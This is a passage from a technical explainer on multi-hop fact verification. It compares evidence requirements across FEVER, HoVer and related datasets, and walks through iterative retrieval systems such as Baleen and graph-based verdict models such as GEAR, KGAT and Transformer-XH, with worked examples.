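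The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that FEVER mostly tests whether a program can find and judge a single sentence, while PolitiHop's annotated evidence usually contains several. Liu and colleagues found that multi-evidence claims make up 9.8% of FEVER's development set, so a system could get all of them wrong and still have a FEVER score as high as 90.2%. On PolitiHop, a system that returned only one sentence per claim would usually return incomplete evidence.

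The mix of verdicts makes the contrast between PolitiHop and FEVER a little more convincing. False claims can need less evidence than true ones, since disproving one part of a claim that joins several is enough to refute it. About 73% of PolitiHop's claims are false, while 68% of FEVER's claims with a definite verdict are supported. From the verdicts alone, one would expect PolitiHop's evidence to be shorter.

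### Evidence counts in later datasets

Later datasets were designed to require more evidence, but their evidence is measured in different units. The figures in the table come from the paper that introduced each dataset.

| Dataset | Claims | One piece of evidence | Amount of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 87,026, written from Wikipedia | A sentence or table cell | On average 1.4 sentences and 3.3 cells per claim |
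| AVeriTeC | 4,568, from fact-checking organisations | A question with its answers | On average 2.57 to 2.60 questions per claim |
| EX-FEVER | 61,265, written from Wikipedia | A Wikipedia page | Two pages for 33,524 claims, three for 27,741 |
| InteGround | 1,625 items, adapted from four sources | A passage or statement | At least two pieces for items from WiCE |
| Benchmark in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking* | Adapted from FEVER, HoVer and WiCE | Mostly a sentence | Mainly one piece for FEVER claims, several for HoVer claims |

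FEVEROUS drops FEVER's preference for single-fact claims. Aly and colleagues showed annotators either four consecutive sentences or a table from a Wikipedia article and asked them to write three claims. The first had to use only that material and, if it was text, combine information from the sentences rather than paraphrase one. The second had to add information from elsewhere on the page or from other pages. The third altered one of the first two. The claims average 25.3 tokens, compared with 9.4 in FEVER.

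FEVEROUS averages 1.4 evidence sentences per claim, compared with the 1.2 that Aly and colleagues give for FEVER. The FEVEROUS average is lowered by the many claims that rest on tables alone. Of the dataset's evidence sets, 34,963 contain only sentences, 28,760 contain only table content and 24,667 contain both. Counting only the sets with sentences, the average would be roughly two.

FEVEROUS also changes what counts as sufficient evidence. FEVER would leave open the claim that Shakira, a Colombian singer, is Canadian. Aly and colleagues found this unnatural, so they told annotators to ask whether the evidence would make them feel misled by the claim and, if so, to treat the claim as refuted. The same sentence can therefore be enough to settle a claim in FEVEROUS but not in FEVER.

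AVeriTeC is a better check on PolitiHop because it also uses real claims but does not let annotators use the fact-checking article as evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues started with 8,000 articles from 50 organisations. Annotators broke each fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answered them from web pages published before the claim. A question could build on an earlier one, which allows multi-hop reasoning.

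Another annotator, who could not see the article, then gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If this verdict differed from the recorded one, new annotators repeated both steps. The researchers discarded the claim if the verdicts still differed. About a quarter of the claims went through this second round.

The average of about 2.6 questions per claim suggests that real claims usually come with several pieces of evidence, even when the journalist's text is excluded. It does not quite show that they *need* several, because nobody tested whether part of the evidence would have been enough. The blind verdict tested only whether all of it was sufficient. The questions also follow the fact-checker's line of argument, so a thorough journalist could lead to a longer list. The ban on later evidence was imperfect too, since about 6% of answers in the development set came from fact-checking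 sites.

The number of hops in an EX-FEVER claim depends on how annotators built it. They took two or three linked Wikipedia pages and replaced a name in one page with a description from the next. One claim, for example, is that an American label belonging to Sony Music reissued John Mayer's debut EP. The relevant pages cover Mayer, the EP *Inside Wants Out* and Columbia Records, but the claim names neither the EP nor the label.

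This procedure makes long chains likely but does not guarantee that each page is necessary. *EX-FEVER* acknowledges that the same information sometimes appears on other pages, but ignores this to keep the annotation manageable. For the 20,353 NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, the number of hops is an even weaker guide to how many pages a claim needs, because annotators wrote all the two-hop claims of this kind, and about half the three-hop ones, to be unrelated to the information on the pages.

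A few recent datasets filter claims by how much evidence each claim needs. *InteGround* (2025) draws partly on WiCE, a collection of naturally occurring claims linked to evidence in Wikipedia. WiCE often lists several valid evidence sets for one claim, and *InteGround* removes every claim that has a set with only one piece of evidence. This is stricter than filtering by average evidence length, because a single one-piece set is enough to exclude a claim.

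*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) combines single-hop and multi-hop claims in one benchmark. The FEVER claims mainly have single-hop evidence with several alternative evidence sets, while the HoVer claims have multi-hop evidence with only one set. The benchmark also includes 200 varied examples from WiCE.

*FactCG* (2025) breaks a claim into triples, each made up of two things and the relation between them. It measures hops by counting how many triples are connected, rather than by counting sentences, pages or questions. By this method, the statement that Justin Bieber's fourth album, *Purpose*, came out in 2015 could have two hops, one for the album's place in his career and one for its date. A single sentence from his Wikipedia page covers both, so a claim can be multi-hop in this sense and still need only one sentence of evidence.

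Researchers still rely heavily on older datasets to test new multi-hop systems. *Trification* (2025) uses 4,000 HoVer claims (1,126 with two hops, 1,835 with three and 1,039 with four) and 2,962 FEVEROUS claims that need only sentences as evidence. *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) and *ReflectFact* (2026) both use HoVer and EX-FEVER. *ReflectFact* leaves out EX-FEVER's NOT ENOUGH INFO claims to match HoVer's labels, which also removes the claims with the least meaningful hop counts.

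## Finding evidence that the claim does not name

Evidence is hard to find when an essential page shares few distinctive words with the claim, as the Republican Party's page does with the claim that John McCain is a conservative. In *HOVER*, Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) set out to collect such claims. Their benchmark, usually written HoVer, contains 26,171 claims that need evidence from two, three or four Wikipedia articles. In their view, an ideal multi-hop claim has at least one supporting document that a program can't reliably find by comparing documents with the claim alone.

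### From two documents to four

Jiang and colleagues started with question-answer pairs from HotpotQA that involved two articles. Crowd workers rewrote each pair as a statement, without adding or dropping information. Workers extended claims to three documents by replacing a name with a description from another article, and repeated this step to extend some of those claims to four.

One claim originally said that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for the 2006 model year, in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series, an American stock-car championship. Checking it requires the pages on the car and the driver, both of which the claim names. A worker then replaced Carpentier's name with "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season" (CART was another American racing series). Checking this version also requires the page on the 1997 season. Workers lengthened it in three different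 ways.

| Documents | Replacement | Shape of the reasoning graph | Required pages the claim does not name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Ford Fusion – Carpentier | None |
| 3 | Carpentier becomes the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season | Chain: Ford Fusion – Carpentier – 1997 season | Carpentier |
| 4 | Ford Fusion becomes the model of car that Trevor Bayne drives | Chain: Bayne – Ford Fusion – Carpentier – 1997 season | Ford Fusion, Carpentier |
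| 4 | The 1997 season becomes the one whose last round was the 1997 Marlboro 500 | Chain: Ford Fusion – Carpentier – 1997 season – Marlboro 500 | Carpentier, 1997 season |
| 4 | NASCAR becomes the group that held an event at Saugus Speedway | Star: Carpentier in the centre, joined to Ford Fusion, the 1997 season and Saugus Speedway | Carpentier |

Each point in these graphs is a page, and each line is a hyperlink or a comparison between two pages.

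A replacement usually adds the new page's title to the claim and removes the name of an old page. The guidelines told workers to include the new title unless it contained the name they were replacing. Adding the 1997 season therefore made Carpentier's page hard to find, but not the season's. The star-shaped claim needs as many documents as the two long chains but leaves only one document unnamed, because NASCAR's own page is not part of the evidence.

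The three-document version shows why word matching fails. Jiang and colleagues tested TF-IDF, which ranks documents by weighted word overlap, much as FEVER's original system did. The most distinctive words on Carpentier's page are his name, which the claim no longer contains. The page still shares "NASCAR" and "Ford Fusion" with the claim, but so do other drivers' pages. Trevor Bayne's, for example, describes him driving a Ford Fusion in the NASCAR Cup Series, so it could match the claim about as well. A program could learn which driver to look up from the page on the 1997 season, but a single search returns all its results before the program has read that page.

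Two-document claims can hide a page too. The claim that *Telos* was an album by a band formed in Indianapolis doesn't name the band.

Workers and automatic methods also altered many claims, for example by negating them or swapping a name, so that the evidence would no longer support them. Annotators then struggled to distinguish claims that the evidence refuted from claims that it neither supported nor refuted. For example, a claim might say that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, while the evidence describes a film he made that year with an English one. This doesn't refute the claim, because Bale could also have made a film with an American director that year. In a check of 100 claims, a new annotator's label matched the original majority only 63% of the time. Merging the labels for these two kinds of claim into one, NOT-SUPPORTED, raised agreement to 90%, so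 HoVer has only two verdicts.

### The arithmetic of complete retrieval

If a program finds each required document independently with probability *r*, the probability *P* that it finds all *k* of them is

$$P = r^k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = P^{1/k}.$$

A program is less likely to find all the evidence for a claim that needs more documents, even if each document is equally easy to find. If the program has a 90% chance of finding each document, independently of the others, it would find every document for 81% of two-document claims but only 66% of four-document claims.

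TF-IDF's results on HoVer fell much faster than this. The table gives Jiang and colleagues' figures for supported claims in the development set, with the value of *r* that each top-100 figure implies. The last column shows what compounding alone would have produced with *r* fixed at its two-document value.

| Documents needed | All in the top 5 | All in the top 100 | Implied *r* (top 100) | Top 100 from compounding alone |
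|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.1% | 80.0% | 0.89 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 39.2% | 0.73 | 71.6% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 15.6% | 0.63 | 64.0% |

So each document behind a longer claim is harder to find, on average. Hidden pages, which the claim does not name, could explain most of this. Suppose that TF-IDF always finds the named pages, and that longer claims resemble the Ford Fusion chains, with one hidden page out of three or two out of four. The chance of finding a hidden page would then be 39.2% for three-document claims and about 39.5% (√0.156) for four-document claims. The close match is partly luck, since some two-document claims also have a hidden page, and star-shaped claims have fewer hidden pages than chains.

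It is also a simplification to assume that the chance of finding one document is independent of finding the others. If some claims have evidence that is all easy to find and others have evidence that is all hard to find, systems will retrieve complete sets more often than one would estimate from the average success rate per document.

Jiang and colleagues also built a full pipeline in which one BERT model re-ranked TF-IDF's top 20 documents, a second selected sentences and a third gave the verdict. They measured it by the HoVer score, the share of claims for which a program gives the correct verdict and finds at least one evidence sentence from every required document. For a claim that needs *k* documents, the benchmark's maintainers consider only the first *k* + 1 documents a program submits and the top two sentences from each, which leaves room for just one wrong document.

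The pipeline scored 14.9% on the development set and 15.3% on the test set. People with unlimited time and access to Wikipedia search scored 81% on a sample of 100 claims. The pipeline's verdicts were correct for 67.6% of development claims, not far above the 63.7% for a model given only the claims. Retrieval was the main obstacle. TF-IDF's top 25 documents contained the complete set of evidence for only 31.8% of supported claims, and the pipeline used at most the top 20. These results are from 2020, and later systems have done far better.

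### Searching in rounds

Most of the later systems use iterative retrieval, which lets the results of one search shape the next. The program first searches with the claim *c*. It reads the documents it finds, *D*₁, and forms a second query from the claim and those documents, then continues in the same way:

$$q_1 = c, \qquad D_t = \text{search}(q_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = f(c, D_1, \ldots, D_t).$$

For the three-document Ford Fusion claim, the first round can find the pages on the car and the 1997 season because the claim names both. The season's page lists Patrick Carpentier as Rookie of the Year, so the second round can search for him.

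A claim can need fewer rounds than it has documents, because one round can find several. In the Trevor Bayne version, the first round can find Bayne and the season, and the second can find the car and Carpentier. The star-shaped version also needs only two rounds. The Marlboro 500 version needs three, since the race leads to the season and only the season leads to the driver.

Systems for FEVER used two rounds of retrieval before HoVer appeared. UNC-NLP, which won the 2018 competition, followed the hyperlinks in the sentences it had selected and looked for more evidence on the linked pages. But it compared each new sentence with the claim alone, and Stammbach and Neumann (2019), in *Team DOMLIN*, argued that even a person could not reliably choose evidence this way. One of their examples, similar to the McCain claim, is that Ryan Gosling has been to a country in Africa. According to his page,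 he has travelled to Chad, and according to Chad's page, the country is in Central Africa.

Stammbach and Neumann trained two BERT models. The first scores each sentence against the claim. If a sentence scores well, the system follows the links on its page, and the second model scores each sentence on the linked pages, given the claim and the high-scoring sentence. The system returns the five highest-scoring sentences across both rounds.

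The second round raised recall from 87.4% to 89.8%. Recall here is the share of claims with a definite verdict for which the system found a complete evidence set. The oracle FEVER score, which assumes that every verdict is correct, rose from 91.6% to 93.2%. The gain in recall amounts to about 320 of the 13,332 development claims that need evidence. Even if all of these were multi-evidence claims, the second round would have helped with only about a sixth of the 1,960 that Liu and colleagues counted.

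Subramanian and Lee (2020), in *Hierarchical Evidence Set Modeling for Automated Fact Extraction and Verification*, used a similar search but kept the results in separate groups. Their system selects up to three sentences in the first round and starts a separate evidence set with each. It then follows the links in each sentence and adds up to two more sentences from the linked pages to that set. This keeps Gosling's travels together with the location of Chad, instead of mixing both with unrelated sentences. Recall reached 90.5%, and the oracle FEVER score reached 93.7%. Without the second round, label accuracy on the development set fell from 75.8% to 73.5%, and the actual FEVER score fell from 73.4% to 71.9%.

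More evidence can also make verdicts worse. Stammbach and Neumann's verdict model classified 56.0% of claims correctly when it always received the five highest-scoring sentences. Accuracy rose to 72.1% when they passed on only those with a positive score and labelled claims with no such sentence NOT ENOUGH INFO. They suspected that the model had learned to treat any long input as a sign of NOT ENOUGH INFO, because most training claims with other labels came with a single sentence.

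Searching in multiple rounds could not have helped much on FEVER, because a single round already found complete evidence for seven in eight claims. HoVer leaves much more room for improvement.

### Baleen

Khattab, Potts and Zaharia (2021) designed Baleen for claims that need several rounds of retrieval. They illustrate it with the HoVer claim that the MVP (most valuable player) of a game umpired by Red Flaherty entered the Baseball Hall of Fame.

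1. The system searches with the claim, finds Flaherty's page and extracts the sentence saying that he umpired in the World Series of 1955, 1958, 1965 and 1970.
2. It adds that sentence to the query, finds the page on the 1965 World Series and extracts the name of its MVP, Sandy Koufax.
3. It adds this fact too, and finds the page saying that Koufax entered the Hall of Fame.

The query grows by about a sentence each time, so later searches use what earlier ones found without adding whole pages to the query. Khattab and colleagues call this condensed retrieval.

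A growing query creates a problem for the search engine, because each page should match only part of it. The page on the 1965 World Series has nothing to do with the other three years in the query. Baleen therefore represents each word piece *i* in the query by its own vector *q*ᵢ and compares it with the vector *d*ⱼ of every word piece in a passage. It keeps the best match for each query piece, and then adds up only the strongest of these matches:

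$$\text{score} = \sum_{i \in \text{top } \hat{N}} \max_j \, (q_i \cdot d_j).$$

Here *N̂* is smaller than the number of word pieces in the query, so parts of the query that don't match a passage need not lower its score. Baleen calculates this score separately for the claim and the added facts, then adds the two.

Training such a system requires knowing which page it should find next, but HoVer lists the required pages in no particular order. In each round, Khattab and colleagues train the search model to find the remaining required pages that it already ranks highly. When they replaced this method with a rule based on page titles, the share of four-page claims for which the system found every required page fell from 85.1% to 65.6%.

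Baleen retrieves 25 passages in each of four rounds, so its total of 100 can be compared with TF-IDF's top 100. The table also includes ColBERT-Hop, a multi-round system that Khattab and colleagues built as a stronger baseline. Brackets show the *r* that each result implies.

| Documents needed | TF-IDF, one round | ColBERT-Hop | Baleen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0% (0.89) | 95.8% (0.98) | 97.7% (0.99) |
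| 3 | 39.2% (0.73) | 77.9% (0.92) | 93.1% (0.98) |
| 4 | 15.6% (0.63) | 47.6% (0.83) | 85.1% (0.96) |

The documents behind longer claims are only slightly harder for Baleen to find. If *r* had stayed at its two-document value, compounding alone would have reduced complete retrieval to about 95% for four-document claims; the actual figure was 85.1%. A hybrid that combined condensed retrieval with a version using whole passages reached 90.0% for four-document claims and 94.5% overall. On the test set, Baleen's HoVer score was 57.5%, nearly four times the original pipeline's.

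Khattab and colleagues also measured how often Baleen had selected exactly the annotated evidence sentences after each round. For four-document claims, the share rose from 4.3% after one round to 28.4% after two, 33.2% after three and 33.3% after four. The small gain from the fourth round fits the Ford Fusion examples, where two or three rounds are enough to find four documents. For two-document claims, the share rose from 40.9% after the first round to 47.3% after the last.

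Some of the remaining errors may be cases where a system found valid evidence other than the annotated evidence. In the Flaherty example, the 1970 World Series would also have supported the claim, because its MVP, Brooks Robinson, is in the Hall of Fame. But the annotated evidence uses the 1965 Series and Koufax, so a system that found the pages on 1970 and Robinson instead would be counted as failing to retrieve the complete set.

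The benchmarks differ in a similar way on verdicts. *Reasoning Paths as Signals*, a 2025 paper on multi-hop verification, reports that multi-hop models have only a limited advantage over single-hop models on FEVER, but a clearer one on HoVer.

### Language models that write the queries

Baleen forms its next query by adding sentences to the old one. More recent systems use a large language model to write the next query. *C-Evolve* (2025), which presents a method for improving prompts automatically, includes examples of the instructions given to the model. The model first condenses the search results into at most three sentences, then writes a query about whatever the summary leaves unresolved. After the second search it summarises again, listing every candidate if it is still unclear which person or thing the claim refers to.

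Repeating the search helps little if the queries are poor. In *Grounding by Trying*, Hsu, Khattab and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma 9b, a small language model, on HoVer. Without special training, it found an average of 40.8% of a claim's required documents after one search and only 50.1% after four. The researchers then had models try several queries for each claim, scored the documents each query retrieved, and trained Gemma to prefer the better queries. This training raised the average only to 47.0% after one search, but to 79.4% after four.

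Average recall is a more lenient measure than complete retrieval. At 79.4% per document, and assuming independence, a system would find all three documents for only about half of three-document claims. *Breaking the Static Graph* (Lau, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also warns that high recall can conceal an incomplete chain of evidence, and reports the share of complete sets as well. Its system uses a language model to give more weight to links that look relevant in a network of entities and passages, then follows links through the network instead of searching repeatedly. The paper reports modest gains in recall and larger gains in complete retrieval across four benchmarks. But its HoVer test used a collection of only 9,440 passages, which makes pages the claim does not name much easier to find than in the whole of Wikipedia.

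Two studies from 2026 improved complete retrieval by rewriting the instructions for a language model that searches. In *From Answers to Policies*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) used one set of models to diagnose another's failures. When a required page is missing, the diagnosing model checks whether the search never returned it, whether it was found but dropped from a summary, or whether it stayed in the summary without influencing the next query. With the revised instructions, GPT-5.6-Luna found every required document for 68.2% of 300 test claims, up from 46.0%. The older GPT-4.1-mini, with instructions developed for it, reached 59.9%. On 300 new claims, those same instructions led to 55.7%, compared with 38.3% for the original ones.

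Zhang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop*, used GEPA, a program that proposes changes to prompts, tests them and keeps the ones that work, to improve a GPT-4.1-mini agent that searched about 5.2 million Wikipedia abstracts in four steps. On claims that require three documents, the agent found all three 60.0% of the time when GEPA tested eight proposals at a time, up from 49.0% when it tested one. The true gain could be noticeably smaller, because this was the best of several settings and the test had only 200 claims, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

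| System | What the figure measures | Result on HoVer |
|---|---|---|
| Baleen, from Khattab and colleagues | Supported claims with every document among 100 passages | 92.2% |
| Trained Gemma 9b, from Hsu and colleagues | Average share of required documents after four searches | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, from Nguyen and colleagues | Claims with every required document | 68.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, from Zhang and colleagues | Three-document claims with every document | 60.0% |

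Baleen's figure is the highest, but that doesn't mean retrieval has got worse since 2021. Baleen could return 100 passages, and its developers trained its search model on HoVer's roughly 18,000 training claims. Zhang and colleagues' agent relied on BM25, a word-matching search engine, and their optimizer had only 350 claims for training and validation. Neither 2026 study tested the strongest models available by the end of that year, which might well find more of the pages that the claim does not name.

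## How graph-based models pass information between sentences

After retrieving evidence, a system has to reach one verdict from several sentences. The claim about the Rodney King riots, for example, needs both the sentence that places them in Los Angeles County and the one that ranks the county as the country's most populous. BERT can compare the two only if they are in the same input. As a compromise, graph-based models run BERT on each sentence separately, then update each sentence's vector using the vectors of other sentences before predicting the verdict.

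### Joining the sentences or merging the verdicts

Zhou and colleagues built two simple systems to compare with GEAR, their graph model. One, BERT-Concat, joins the retrieved sentences into a single text and gives it to BERT with the claim. Every word can then attend to every other word, so BERT can match "Los Angeles County" in one sentence with the same name in another. The drawback is that all the evidence together must fit in 240 tokens, which is only 48 per sentence if there are five.

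The other system, BERT-Pair, runs BERT on the claim with one sentence at a time. Each run produces a probability for each of the three labels, and the system then has to merge these verdicts. An obvious method is a weighted average. If *p(y|s)* is the probability of label *y* given sentence *s* alone, and the weights *w* are positive or zero and sum to 1, then

$$p(y) = \sum_s w_s\, p(y\mid s) \;\le\; \max_s\, p(y\mid s).$$

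A weighted average can't give a label a higher probability than the highest one assigned from any single sentence. Suppose the model assigns SUPPORTED a probability of 0.15 and NOT ENOUGH INFO 0.80 from the sentence about the riots, and 0.10 and 0.85 from the sentence about the county. Both verdicts are sensible, since neither sentence settles the claim alone. But no choice of weights can raise SUPPORTED above 0.15, even though the two sentences together prove the claim. Zhou and colleagues found that BERT-Pair worked best when it took the verdict of the highest-ranked sentence, which is the special case where one sentence gets all the weight.

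Averaging the predictions from individual sentences can occasionally rank SUPPORTED first when no single sentence does. If one sentence's prediction is 0.4 SUPPORTED and 0.6 REFUTED, and another's is 0.4 SUPPORTED and 0.6 NOT ENOUGH INFO, their equally weighted average is 0.4 for SUPPORTED and 0.3 for each of the other labels. This can happen only when the label that outranks SUPPORTED differs between sentences. If NOT ENOUGH INFO is more likely than SUPPORTED for every sentence, as in the riots example, it is also more likely in the average.

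The same limit applies to averages of probability distributions in general. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, pointed out that such a mixture "cannot be sharper than the individual models" in it. Hinton instead proposed multiplying the distributions and rescaling them, which can give a much sharper result when each model rules out different possibilities. Here, that method would make the result worse by raising NOT ENOUGH INFO to about 0.97, because both sentences already give that label the highest probability.

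A better rule for merging verdicts would have a similar problem, because a verdict of NOT ENOUGH INFO doesn't record what the sentence established or what was missing. Two irrelevant sentences could produce much the same numbers as the two about Los Angeles County. The system has to combine the sentences' content before it reaches a verdict.

BERT-Pair can still get such claims right, because its verdicts on single sentences are less cautious than those in the example. Zhou and colleagues trained it by giving each gold sentence the label of the whole claim, so a sentence with only half of the evidence still counted as an example of SUPPORTED. A system trained this way may confidently support the riots claim from the first sentence alone. But that sentence doesn't distinguish the true claim from one that puts the riots in the *least* populous county, so the system could tell them apart only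 by using what BERT learned about Los Angeles in pretraining.

### GEAR: exchanging summary vectors

GEAR treats the retrieved sentences as an evidence graph in which each node is one sentence paired with the claim. Every node has an edge to every other node and to itself. BERT processes each pair, and the resulting CLS vector becomes the node's starting vector. Including the claim in every node matters because the claim determines which information in a sentence is worth passing on.

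The nodes then exchange information by a form of attention. For each pair of nodes *i* and *j*, a small neural network takes their vectors *h* side by side and computes a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and each node's new vector is the weighted sum of the old ones:

$$p_{ij} = W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_0\,[h_i ; h_j]\big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(p_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(p_{ik})}, \qquad h_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j .$$

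*W*₀ and *W*₁ are matrices that the model learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One such exchange is a layer, and Zhou and colleagues tried zero to three layers. An aggregator then merges the node vectors into one by taking their mean, taking the largest value in each position, or weighting the nodes by comparing them with a separate BERT vector for the claim. A final layer converts the merged vector into a verdict.

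Zhou and colleagues say that the graph can pass the county's rank to the node about the riots, and that the combined information supports the claim. But in their equations, each exchange only averages the vectors, without transforming them. With the mean or the claim-weighted aggregator, the final layer therefore receives a weighted average of the original BERT vectors, however many exchanges came before. Its scores are the same weighted average of the scores it would give each original vector on its own. If NOT ENOUGH INFO would score higher than SUPPORTED for every sentence separately, SUPPORTED can't score higher after the exchange either.

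So the averaging argument still applies to GEAR, although it now concerns scores instead of probabilities. What the graph adds is a better way to choose the weights. Because they depend on pairs of sentences, the model could give the riots sentence more weight when the county sentence is present than when it is missing. That is a real way of using two sentences jointly, but it works only if at least one of the original vectors already leans towards the right label. BERT-Pair's training on partial evidence makes this fairly likely, and GEAR takes its vectors from BERT-Pair. (The aggregator that takes the largest values doesn't have this limit, because its output need not be an average.)

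One of Zhou and colleagues' examples seems to show this kind of selection. For the claim that Al Jardine is an American rhythm guitarist, the model retrieved five sentences, and for each of them it put most of the attention weight on the two in the gold evidence. It gave little weight to the other three, including one about a rock climber called Ray Jardine.

Designs of this kind are still in use. *MEVER* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims against both text and images, applies a graph network similar to GEAR's to graphs of at most five nodes.

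### KGAT: comparing individual words

GEAR passes information between sentences only after BERT has reduced each sentence to one vector. The Kernel Graph Attention Network (KGAT), designed by Liu and colleagues, keeps BERT's vector for every token as well as the CLS vector, and compares tokens from different nodes to decide what to pass between them.

Suppose node *q* is to send information to node *p*. KGAT first computes the cosine similarity *M* between each token *i* in *q* and each token *j* in *p*, a number close to 1 when their vectors point in nearly the same direction. It then summarises the similarities for each token in *q* with 21 functions called kernels:

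$$M_{ij} = \cos\!\big(H^q_i, H^p_j\big), \qquad K_k(M_i) = \log \sum_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{(M_{ij}-\mu_k)^2}{2\delta_k^2}\right).$$

*H* stands for the token vectors. Each kernel outputs roughly the logarithm of the number of tokens in *p* whose similarity to token *i* is near the kernel's centre, *μ*. The width *δ* determines how near. For example, if token *i*'s similarities to three tokens in *p* are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, a kernel with centre 0.9 and width 0.1 counts two matches and outputs log 2, about 0.69. A kernel of the same width centred on 0.5 counts almost none and outputs about −6.9. Together, the 21 outputs show how many tokens in *p* match token *i* closely, loosely or not at all.

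A linear layer and softmax turn these outputs into a weight *α* for each token in *q*. The weighted sum of the token vectors is the message from *q* to *p*. A second attention step gives each message a weight *β*, and KGAT places the weighted sum of the messages beside *p*'s own CLS vector, *z*:

$$\hat z^{\,q\to p} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, H^q_i, \qquad v^p = \Big[\sum_q \beta^{q\to p}\, \hat z^{\,q\to p}\; ;\; z^p\Big].$$

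The message can differ for each recipient, whereas a GEAR node sends the same vector to every other node. In the Jardine example, the message from the guitarist sentence to the musician sentence puts most weight on "rhythm guitarist", which the musician sentence lacks, and some on "Al Jardine". When Liu and colleagues replaced the kernels with ordinary dot-product attention, the weights were spread almost evenly over the sentence.

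Placing the two vectors side by side also avoids the averaging problem in GEAR, because the next layer can add the neighbours' contribution to the node's own. If the model needs a score of 3 to predict SUPPORTED, and each half of the evidence contributes 2, the halves are enough only together. Liu and colleagues also train BERT and the graph together, so BERT can learn to produce vectors that are useful to other nodes.

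KGAT then makes a separate prediction at each node and merges the predictions in a last step called the readout:

$$P(y) = \sum_p P(y \mid n^p, G)\; P(n^p \mid G).$$

*P(y | nᵖ, G)* is the verdict at node *p* after it has received messages from the rest of the graph, *G*. *P(nᵖ | G)* is the node's weight. A second group of kernels, the node kernels, sets this weight by comparing the claim's words with those of the evidence sentence, so sentences that match the claim well tend to get more weight.

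This is a weighted average of verdicts, like the one that failed for BERT-Pair, but each verdict can now depend on all the sentences. The average still can't exceed the highest probability given by any single node. For the riots claim to come out as SUPPORTED with a probability of 0.9, at least one node must reach 0.9 before the readout, so the model must combine the evidence during the exchange.

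### Transformer-XH: exchange inside the language model

GEAR and KGAT both finish encoding each sentence with BERT before passing any information between sentences. Transformer-XH ("XH" stands for "extra hop"), by Zhao and colleagues, moves this exchange into the Transformer itself, so that information from one sentence can affect how the network processes the words of another.

Each layer *l* begins with ordinary self-attention within each sentence *τ*, which gives every token *i* a new vector, *h*.

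Extra hop attention then connects the sentences. It uses only their CLS vectors, at position 0, which Zhao and colleagues call attention hubs. The CLS vector of sentence *τ* attends to that of every sentence *η* with which it shares an edge (*e* = 1):

$$\hat h^l_{\tau,0} = \sum_{\eta:\, e_{\tau\eta}=1} \operatorname{softmax}_\eta\!\left(\frac{\hat q_{\tau,0}\cdot \hat k_{\eta,0}}{\sqrt d}\right) \hat v_{\eta,0} .$$

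The hats mark a second set of queries, keys and values. The model learns these from scratch, while the attention within sentences starts with BERT's trained parameters. A linear layer merges the two results for the CLS vector and leaves the other tokens as they were:

$$\tilde h^l_{\tau,0} = \text{Linear}\big([\,h^l_{\tau,0}\,;\,\hat h^l_{\tau,0}\,]\big), \qquad \tilde h^l_{\tau,i} = h^l_{\tau,i} \ \text{ for } i \neq 0 .$$

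The ordinary words receive the new information one layer later, when they attend to their own sentence's CLS vector. Zhao and colleagues use three rounds of extra hop attention, in the last layers of the network. The version of BERT they start from has 12 layers, so the sequence is:

1. In layers 1 to 9, each sentence goes through BERT without any information from the others.
2. In layer 10, the CLS vectors exchange information for the first time.
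3. In layer 11, the words of each sentence can draw on what their CLS vector received. The CLS vector also has a new query, so it can pick out different words from its own sentence than before. The CLS vectors then exchange information again.
4. In layer 12, the CLS vector can draw on words that the first exchange has already changed. A third exchange follows, and the CLS vectors go to the readout.

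For the riots claim, information about the county's rank could reach the riots sentence in layer 10. In layer 11, the network could give more attention to the words "Los Angeles County" in that sentence, because they now bear on the claim. GEAR can't do this because it no longer has the individual words when its nodes exchange information.

*GraphFormers* (2021) also exchanges one vector per text between Transformer layers, but does so throughout almost the whole network instead of only near the end. The exchange comes before the attention within each text, which can then pass the new information to the words in the same layer.

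For FEVER, Zhao and colleagues take the five highest-ranked sentences from Liu and colleagues' retrieval system and connect each one to all the others. As in KGAT, a node's text contains the claim, the title of the Wikipedia page and the sentence. After the last layer, one small classifier gives each node a verdict, *p(y|τ)*, and another gives it an importance, *p(s|τ)*. The readout is again a weighted average:

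$$p(y) = \sum_\tau p(s\mid\tau)\; p(y\mid\tau).$$

If three nodes give SUPPORTED probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and their importances are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the claim's SUPPORTED probability is (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.78.

KGAT learns its weights only from the final verdicts. Transformer-XH is trained both to reach the correct verdict and to put weight on the sentences that FEVER's annotators marked as evidence, but neither objective requires the verdict to depend on more than one sentence.

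### Three sentences through two layers

A small invented example shows how facts spread through the graph. It uses the EX-FEVER claim that an American label belonging to Sony Music reissued John Mayer's debut EP, and assumes one sentence for each of three facts:

- Sentence A says that *Inside Wants Out* is Mayer's debut EP.
- Sentence B says that Columbia Records reissued *Inside Wants Out*.
- Sentence C says that Columbia Records is an American label belonging to Sony Music.

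Let each CLS vector have three numbers, which record how much it contains of the facts in A, B and C. (A real vector has 768, and no single one stands for a fact.) The starting vectors are

$$A = (1,0,0), \qquad B = (0,1,0), \qquad C = (0,0,1).$$

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that attention within sentences leaves these vectors unchanged, each hop value is the vector itself, and the linear layer adds the hop result to the existing vector. Suppose also that the attention score between two sentences is 1 if both name the EP or both name the label, as A and B do, and 0 otherwise, as with A and C.

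First, connect every sentence to every other, as on FEVER. A attends to B and C with scores of 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Its new vector is

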